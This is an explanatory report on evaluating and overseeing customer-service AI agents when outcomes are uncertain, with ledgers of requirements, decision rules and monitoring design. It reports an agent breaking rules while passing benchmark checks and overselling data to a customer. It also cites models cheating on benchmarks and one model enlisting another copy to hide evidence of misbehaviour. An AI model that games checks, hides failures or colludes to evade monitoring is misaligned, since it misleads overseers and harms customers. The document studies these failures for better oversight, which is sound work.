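The rule checker found 30 runs in which the agent restored a line even though the contract had ended, and the benchmark had scored 22 of these as successes. The support check found a different failure in a run where the agent broke none of the rules. The agent read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of her 15 gigabytes, told her she had plenty left, and then sold her another gigabyte for $2.

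The early-warning monitor added little. It caught 161 of the 231 runs that failed the benchmark's check but none of the 30 forbidden restorations, because its training labels did not cover them. Its agreement with the benchmark is therefore not independent confirmation. When Huang trained the monitor on the restorations instead, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

The agent passed the benchmark's check in 225 runs (49%), and the methods left only 49 runs (11%) unflagged. Neither figure measures how often the agent behaved properly. Some flags are probably false alarms, and an action without support can still turn out to be right. The 49 unflagged runs are no evidence of compliance, because each method detects only its own kind of failure. Huang also excluded one of the twenty rules from the count, a ban on combining text and a tool call in one message. The agent broke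 that rule in 452 runs, so including it would leave at most 4 runs unflagged.

### A ledger of requirements

Huang therefore reports on requirements instead of giving one score. Each requirement comes with a standard of proof, which may be exact (it holds in every possible run, under stated assumptions), tied to a test suite (it applied at least once and the agent never broke it there) or a limit on risk (the probability of a violation is below some figure, with a stated confidence). A ledger then puts each requirement in one of three states:

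- established, if the evidence meets the standard;
- addressed but not established, if some available method can check the requirement but the evidence doesn't meet the standard;
- unaddressed, if no available method can check it to that standard.

| Requirement | Standard | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer before changing her account | test suite | established | applied in 302 runs, no violations |
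| No restoration after a record of an ended contract | test suite | addressed but not established | 30 violations in 32 runs |
| The same rule, with software that blocks forbidden calls | exact | established | the software refuses every such call, if all calls pass through it |
| The other rules, with that software in place | test suite | addressed but not established | nobody has run the agent this way |
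| No restoration after a contract has really ended | exact | unaddressed | no log shows the true state of the contract |

The middle state isn't the same as "uncertain". Readers need the reason for a state as well as the state itself, because the second requirement in the table is violated, while the fourth hasn't been checked.

Seven of the twenty rules are established on the test suite. That doesn't mean the agent will always follow them. One of the seven allows at most one tool call per message, and the agent never broke it. To find out how high the true violation rate could still be, suppose that a fraction p of tasks leads to a violation. The chance of seeing none in 114 independent tasks is (1 − p)¹¹⁴. This chance falls to 5% when

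p = 1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

so, with 95% confidence, the rate is at most 2.6%. Using all 456 runs would give a limit of 0.66%, but four attempts at the same task are too similar to count as four independent pieces of evidence. The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and only to that one rule as worded. Another of the seven rules, "check usage before selling more data", has no violations either, and the agent obeyed it in the run where it sold a gigabyte that the customer didn't need.

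A good outcome score doesn't show that an agent followed the rules, because the agent could pass the benchmark's check and break a rule in every run. To put an upper bound on the share of runs with a violation, evaluators also have to measure how often a run passes the check despite one. If at most 5% of runs fail the check, and an audit shows that at most 3% of all runs pass it while breaking a rule, then at most 8% of runs break a rule. If each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, their sum holds with at least 90% confidence.

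### Requirements on a rate

Companies often state goals about the rate itself, such as "the agent handles at least 85% of refunds correctly". A goal like this has a status of its own, and the monitor can read it from the limits. It is satisfied if the lower limit is at least 85%, violated if the upper limit is below 85%, and uncertain otherwise. For the shop's 1,000 runs, with limits of 70% and 92%:

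| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| At least 70% succeed | satisfied |
| At least 85% succeed | uncertain |
| At least 95% succeed | violated |

The 85% requirement becomes satisfied once 850 runs are satisfied and violated once more than 150 are violated, regardless of the remaining runs. The audit doesn't settle whether the requirement is met, because its interval, 80.2% to 85.9%, includes 85%. If the reviewers kept finding successes in 60% of cases, a sample of about 90 would rule out 85%, provided the interval accounts for the share of the 220 cases they had reviewed. They should fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the interval excludes 85% would give a wrong answer more than 5% of the time.

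Earlier methods handle uncertain cases less carefully. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, introduced requirements about the success of other requirements. In their example, an ambulance dispatch system's searches of its call database must succeed 95% of the time each week. They calculate the rate as successes divided by successes plus failures, so undecided cases are not counted. The refund agent scores 89.7% by this formula and meets the 85% requirement. Another of their patterns limits the number of failures, for example to one a week, so an undecided case has the same effect as a success.

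But Souza and colleagues also allow a requirement on the undecided state. For example, staff must decide within five minutes whether an emergency call duplicates an earlier one, and either answer satisfies the requirement. The shop could likewise require that 95% of refunds have a settled status within ten days. An agent or a phone desk that leaves too many outcomes open would then violate that requirement.

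Rates based on a few cases are unstable. In *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde start a three-valued monitor at every observation of a system and divide the number of true verdicts by the total number of true and false verdicts. In an example from flood detection, the rate at which a problem occurs is "not available" at first, jumps to 100% after one settled case, and falls to 50% after another. Their system switches to a backup measure when a goal's rate falls too low, so an unstable rate could trigger a harmful change. They advise waiting for enough observations to reach a chosen accuracy, although this makes the system slower to react.

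### Who gains when outcomes stay uncertain

Suppose the agent's developer stops recording phone calls, and 60 of the 80 violated runs become uncertain. The agent has done nothing differently.

| Treatment of uncertain runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count as violated | 70% | 70% |
| Count each as half a success | 81% | 84% |
| Drop | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| Count as satisfied | 92% | 98% |

Under three of the four treatments, the developer benefits from losing evidence of failure. Counting uncertain runs as violated is the only treatment that removes this incentive, but it also blames the agent when a phone desk doesn't share its records.

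A random audit removes most of the temptation without that unfairness. The agent succeeded in about 132 of what are now 280 uncertain runs, or 47%. A random sample will on average find the same share, so the estimate is again 83.2%. Losing the records therefore widens the interval but doesn't raise the estimate, as long as the reviewers can get the facts elsewhere, such as from customers. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample, and only after the runs have ended, so that nobody knows in advance which runs will need good records.

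An agent, like its developer, can have an incentive to hide failures. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for actions that improve a measured result, so if results that no one can check carry no penalty, it can also reward hiding a failure. Agents already look for other ways to raise their scores. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that in CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehaviour. The monitor should therefore take its evidence from logs that the agent can't edit, and auditors should investigate gaps in those logs before other uncertain cases.

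Evaluators can be more or less independent of the companies whose models they test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

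The easiest way to avoid uncertain results is to test only what a program can check. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work, though it doesn't accuse anyone of doing so on purpose. METR has started to widen its tests. Its November 2026 update includes tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A suite limited to tasks with automatic checks would have had full coverage but missed this weakness.

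Coverage can be manipulated in the same way. On the first evening of the refund, three of the six leaves have a settled status, so coverage is 50%. If the shop splits B into ten small checks of the database row, 12 of 15 leaves are settled and coverage rises to 80%, though the monitor has no new information about the phone call, the chat or the bank. Coverage is harder to inflate when it is reported separately for each goal, especially with the reasons beside it. From the entry "C2: 40% of calls unobserved", the shop can see that it should ask for the phone desk's records, which it couldn't learn from a total of 80%.

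The shop should also publish its list of goals before the runs start. It should then report a result for every goal on the list, as XCCDF requires for security scans. Otherwise someone can raise both coverage and the success rate by deleting an unchecked goal afterwards.

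## Deciding what to do when a status is uncertain

If 220 of the shop's 1,000 refunds are uncertain, someone still has to decide what to do about each of them. For the refund on its first evening, the shop has six options:

- Proceed: close the case as if everything had gone well.
- Hold: leave the case open and change nothing for now.
- Gather more evidence: ask the phone desk for its call records.
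- Refer the case to a person: ask whoever wrote the loyalty policy what it means.
- Undo: cancel the transfer while the payment provider still allows it.
- Stop: take the agent off this case, or off refunds altogether.

Which of these options make sense depends on why the status is uncertain. Holding makes sense for E, which is pending, but not for C2, which is unobserved. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give similar advice for agents in companies. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what it means; if a source is out of date, fetch a newer one; and if approval is missing, go to someone who can give it. They argue that longer reasoning helps only when the standard for a good answer is clear and the agent's answer falls short of it. Their framework is conceptual, and the claim that it works better than extra reasoning is still a hypothesis.

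### Accept, reject or check

A check may be possible but not worth its price. For C2, the shop can accept (close the case), reject (assume the customer heard nothing, and send her a letter with a voucher) or check the call records first. Let p be the probability that the goal was met, A the cost of a wrong acceptance, R the cost of a wrong rejection, and k the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The expected cost of each choice is:

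- accept: (1 − p) × A
- reject: p × R
- check: k

Accepting costs no more than checking if (1 − p) × A ≤ k, which means p ≥ 1 − k/A. Rejecting costs no more than checking if p ≤ k/R. Between these two thresholds, the shop should check.

Suppose a wrong acceptance costs $100, a wrong rejection $20 and a check $5. The shop should then accept if p is at least 0.95, reject if p is at most 0.25, and check otherwise.

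| Probability that the goal was met | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $90 | $2 | $5 | reject |
| 0.50 | $50 | $10 | $5 | check |
| 0.90 | $10 | $18 | $5 | check |
| 0.98 | $2 | $19.60 | $5 | accept |

The rule depends on p being a real probability, so if p comes from an AI judge, the shop has to calibrate the judge's scores first.

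As checks get more expensive, the middle band shrinks. It disappears when k reaches A × R / (A + R), which is about $16.67 here. Above that price, the shop should never check and needs only one threshold, A / (A + R), or 0.83, accepting above it and rejecting below it.

Some real checks give no answer, for example because the phone desk has lost half of its records. If a check settles the question only half the time, the shop pays $10 on average for each answer, so the thresholds move to 0.90 and 0.50, the same as for a perfect check that costs $10.

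Other checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a $5 check is right 90% of the time, whether or not the goal was met, and the shop acts on its result. At p = 0.5, checking costs 5 + 0.1 × (10 + 50) = $11 on average, compared with $10 for rejecting outright. Checking is the cheapest option only when p is between about 0.54 and 0.92. A second AI judge may be worth even less, since AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

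For a pending goal, waiting is itself a check, and k is the cost of the delay.

### Which leaf to check first

On day six, suppose C2, D and E are all still uncertain, E because the bank has confirmed nothing. A and B are satisfied and the email bounced, so the root is satisfied only if all three open leaves are. A single violation settles it. The shop's estimates might be:

| Leaf | Check | Cost | Chance of a violation | Chance per dollar |
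|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2: phone call | get the call records | $2 | 30% | 15% |
| D: true statements | ask the author of the policy | $10 | 40% | 4% |
| E: money in the bank | trace the transfer | $4 | 2% | 0.5% |

Suppose two checks cost c₁ and c₂ and have chances q₁ and q₂ of finding a violation. If the shop starts with check 1, it pays c₁ + (1 − q₁) × c₂ on average, because it needs check 2 only if check 1 finds no violation. If it starts with check 2, it pays c₂ + (1 − q₂) × c₁ on average. Starting with check 1 is therefore cheaper if q₁/c₁ is larger than q₂/c₂.

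The shop should therefore check the leaves in order of their chance of violation per dollar of checking cost, highest first, assuming that the checks are reliable and the leaves fail independently. Here that means checking C2, then D, then E, which settles the root's status for $10.68 on average. Starting with D, the leaf most likely to be violated, and then checking C2 and E would cost $12.88 on average.

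The shop can also stop before the root is settled. If C2 and D both turn out to be satisfied, the root has a 98% chance of being satisfied. Accepting it then has an expected loss of $2 (2% of $100), which is less than the $4 it costs to trace the transfer. The shop can close the case, but its records should still show E as unobserved.

For an OR goal, the aim is instead to find a success, because one is enough to satisfy the goal. If the shop didn't know what had happened to the email either, the cheapest way to settle C would be to start with the channel with the highest chance of success per dollar.

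### Rules for holding and refusing

Some organisations decide without probabilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, describe a design for agents that change engineering files, such as the model of a cooling plate for a battery. An error there can pass into manufacturing and certification. The system collects two sets of findings about a proposed change, V for confirmed violations and U for required facts that are still unknown:

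- If V contains anything, the system refuses the change and keeps the list of unknowns.
- If V is empty but U is not, the system holds the change.
- If both are empty, and the system has completed a fixed list of mandatory checks, it can accept the change.

Suppose a plate must stay at or below 40 °C and its pressure drop also has a limit. If a simulation gives 43 °C and nobody has calculated the pressure drop, the system rejects the change but still lists the pressure drop as unknown. The engineer then knows that she needs to calculate it, as well as fix the temperature, before she resubmits the design.

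The first two conditions work like Kleene's AND. The mandatory list guards against passing a change that shows no violations or unknowns only because nobody checked. Someone with authority over the requirements must set the list in advance and match each requirement to a check. If the list includes the diameter of the mounting holes but no program can measure it, that requirement counts as unknown and the change can't pass. XCCDF's tables, by contrast, let a rule pass with an unchecked part.

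Before an accepted change goes into the official design, the system confirms that the design, the change and the rules are still the ones it checked. If another team has updated the design in the meantime, the agent has to redo the work against the new version.

Wang and colleagues built prototypes of only some parts of this design. They found no hazardous commits in 29 test cases. They present this result as a measure of conformance to a fixed set of cases, not as a probability of safety. They also found prototypes that omitted mandatory checks or discarded negative findings. A rule like this can't help if the program that reads the measurements doesn't report violations.

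This design accepts only at p = 1 and refuses only at p = 0. The accept, reject or check rule comes close to the same policy when the loss from a check is very small compared with the loss from either mistake. That may well be the case for a part about to go into production, but rarely for a $5 refund.

### When an action may already have happened

Suppose the refund agent asks the payment provider to send $100, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The provider may or may not have sent the money. If the agent repeats the request, the customer may get $200, and if it doesn't, she may get nothing.

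Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, study this problem for agents that control physical devices. They prove that in some situations no controller can guarantee all three of the following:

- It never claims completion when the goal is unmet.
- It never causes the effect twice.
- It eventually completes the task successfully.

The result compares two histories. In one the action took effect exactly once, and in the other it didn't take effect at all. The proof needs four conditions:

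1. The action took effect in one history and not in the other.
2. Everything the controller can observe is the same in both until it tries again, however long it waits and whatever read-only checks it makes.
3. A new attempt is necessary in the history without the effect and would duplicate the effect in the other.
4. No outside event reveals which history is real or brings about the missing effect.

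The device or service must also have no way to recognise a duplicate request or reverse an extra effect.

The proof compares two histories that give the controller the same information. In the history where the action failed, the controller can't truthfully claim completion, so it must eventually try again. It therefore also tries again in the history where the action succeeded, causing a duplicate. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the controller must retry with probability 1 in the first history to be certain of finishing, and it then does the same in the second. Li and colleagues don't present this as a new general principle, since engineers have long known that a failed remote call may or may not have run.

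Whoever designs the agent therefore has to decide which guarantee to give up:

| Response to the lost reply | Guarantee given up |
|---|---|
| Report that the refund was sent | no false claims of completion |
| Send the request again | no duplicates |
| Stop and report the status as uncertain | eventual success |

An agent that can't tell whether it sent a reminder email can retry, because a duplicate is a small nuisance. It should normally stop if it is unsure whether a payment went through or a dose of medicine was given.

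A better solution is to remove one of the conditions. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets them recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Others let the agent check whether a transfer exists. After a timeout, the design by Wang and colleagues treats the outcome as unknown and queries the job by its key before resubmitting it. If an outside tool offers no way to check the outcome or compensate for a duplicate, the system holds off on resubmitting.

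The system built by Li and colleagues applies more detailed rules. In one of their tasks, a simulated household robot opens a cabinet, puts an object inside and closes the door. When the agent asks to repeat a step, the response depends on the evidence:

- If reliable evidence shows that the step failed, the agent may retry, provided that the rules for that device permit it and some of its retry allowance is left.
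- If the step succeeded but something later undid it, the agent may repair the damage. For example, it may reopen a cabinet that has swung shut before the object is inside.
- If nobody knows whether the step succeeded, the agent may look again or stop, but it may not repeat the step.
- If the effect is still in place, the system rejects the repeat as unnecessary.

Renaming the tool or changing the plan doesn't reset the agent's retry limit. The rules must also allow for a slow first attempt, because a transfer that hasn't arrived may still be on its way.

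To test the system, Li and colleagues ran it on 17 simulated combinations of faults and requests, 14 of which allowed the task to be completed. They compared it with their own reproductions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls, and with an agent whose requests went straight to the device:

| Method | Completed with adequate evidence, out of 14 | Unjustified repeats |
|---|---|---|
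| ADF-EA | 14 | 0 |
| ToolGate | 9 | 7 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 | 11 |
| Direct requests | 11 | 10 |

The test somewhat favours ADF-EA, because ADF-EA's designers also chose the faults. Verified Tool Calls uses idempotency keys, but the simulator had no service that recognised them, so the method might cause fewer duplicates with a real payment provider.

Stopping also has drawbacks. In three household runs, the robot put the object in its container, but the simulation withheld the evidence. The system blocked all four attempts to repeat the step, and the agents eventually stopped with the container still open. In a robot-arm test, the arm met the physical goal, but the system again lacked evidence and did not report completion. The system made no false claims in these cases, but a person would have had to check the results.

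### Slowing down instead of stopping

Sometimes an agent can keep working under tighter limits. The rover built by Langford and colleagues does this when its camera-based object detector may no longer be reliable. The detector was trained mostly on images taken in clear weather, but the rover is meant for construction sites, where trucks raise dust.

A second neural network looks at the same camera images and predicts how much the conditions will reduce the detector's recall, the share of objects that it finds. The rover's response depends on the prediction:

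| Predicted loss of recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | little impact | carry on as normal |
| 5% to under 10% | degraded | drive more slowly and keep further away from objects |
| 10% or more | compromised | halt |

In one scenario, a passing truck raises a dust cloud near a worker. The network predicts worse detection, so the rover lowers its top speed and keeps farther from obstacles until the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras and the rover halts. It returns to its normal settings when the glare is gone.

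Even halting can be dangerous, for example during a fast turn, so the design includes a step that waits until the rover can safely change its behaviour.

Langford and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a 1:5-scale vehicle, and pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale test at a construction site. The second network is also a learned model, trained on simulated rain, dust and lens flare, so its prediction may be wrong in conditions unlike these. If it classifies a bad image as good, the rover continues at full speed.

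A refund agent could have a cautious mode too. If the identity service is down, the agent could still answer questions about returns but make no changes to accounts.

### When too many cases are on hold

A shop that holds every uncertain refund for review may soon spend most of its time on reviews. If each refund has 20 required subgoals and the monitor can confirm each one 95% of the time, about 64% of correctly handled refunds would be put on hold. At 1,000 refunds a day and ten minutes per review, that is about 107 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 13 full-time reviewers.

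The reviews may also get worse as the queue grows. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between cases make errors harder for people to detect. They consider it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the minimum amount of review. Suppose the agent gets a share s of its outputs right, and reviewers catch and correct a share c of the errors they see. If they review a share f of all outputs at random, the final success rate is s + f × (1 − s) × c. To reach a target t, they must review at least

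f = (t − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors and the target accuracy is 80%, so reviewers have to check at least 85% of the outputs. If fatigue lowers their catch rate to 50%, the required share rises to 111%, which means they would miss the target even if they checked everything.

This is a theoretical model with a constant catch rate, not a measurement of real reviewers. It also assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random, and a monitor with three statuses should do better than random selection. Reaching the target depends on the share of errors that reviewers see, so if the monitor can concentrate 86% of the errors in half of the outputs, reviewing that half is enough.

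Azevedo also warns that corrections can hide a weak agent. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, customers see a success rate of 90%. A shop should record how often the agent was right before correction, so that it doesn't mistakenly relax its checks because of the 90%.

### Holding fewer cases

The shop can shorten the queue by making the threshold depend on the risk. If a check costs $5, the shop should accept at a confidence of 0.50 when a wrong acceptance costs $10, at 0.95 when it costs $100 and at 0.995 when it costs $1,000. Armesto and Kolb include the same idea in their definition of what an agent may do on its own. They don't set exact thresholds and require only that the confidence needed never falls as the action becomes more serious.

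In one example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class is the same and the fare rises by at most $200. Otherwise it has to ask. The company approves this rule once, so nobody has to approve every ticket.

Being able to undo an action also reduces the risk. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. If the shop can correct a mistaken refund for $30 instead of losing $100, its threshold for accepting falls from 0.95 to 0.83. But this works only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be reversed.

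Another remedy is a time limit with a stated default. The travel agent can reserve a seat while it waits for approval, and it releases the seat if the request fails. The cost rule can also supply a default. Once time has run out and no further check is possible, the shop must accept or reject, and the threshold is 0.83 with the original costs. If C2 has a 70% chance of being satisfied, the default is to send the customer a letter.

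The default decides the action but leaves the status uncertain. If the shop recorded C2 as violated because a reviewer ran out of time, its failure rate would depend on how busy the reviewers were. A default of "approve" is risky for irreversible actions, because an agent that floods the queue would get more of its requests approved. The shop should count how often a default takes effect and treat a rising number as a sign that the queue is too long.

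A hold can also apply to only part of a task. Wang and colleagues let a long simulation continue after its authorisation has expired, if that is safe and useful, but nobody may use the result until the system has checked it against current conditions. That way, the computation isn't wasted if approval is granted.

The most lasting remedy is to design tasks so that someone can check whether they are complete. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a person or agent delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator divides the task further until each part suits an available check, such as an automated test. The researchers don't report any trials of this method.

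For the refund, the shop could have the phone desk record every call's result in a shared log, rewrite the ambiguous paragraph about loyalty points, and choose a payment provider that accepts idempotency keys. If these changes reduced the cost of a check from $5 to $1, the thresholds would become 0.99 and 0.05. The shop would then check more cases, but its expected cost per case would never exceed $1.

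Some goals can't be divided into checkable parts. A shop can verify the amount, date and recipient of a refund, but whether the agent treated an upset customer fairly is a matter of judgement. For goals like that, reserving some of the reviewers' time makes more sense than continuing to look for a test.
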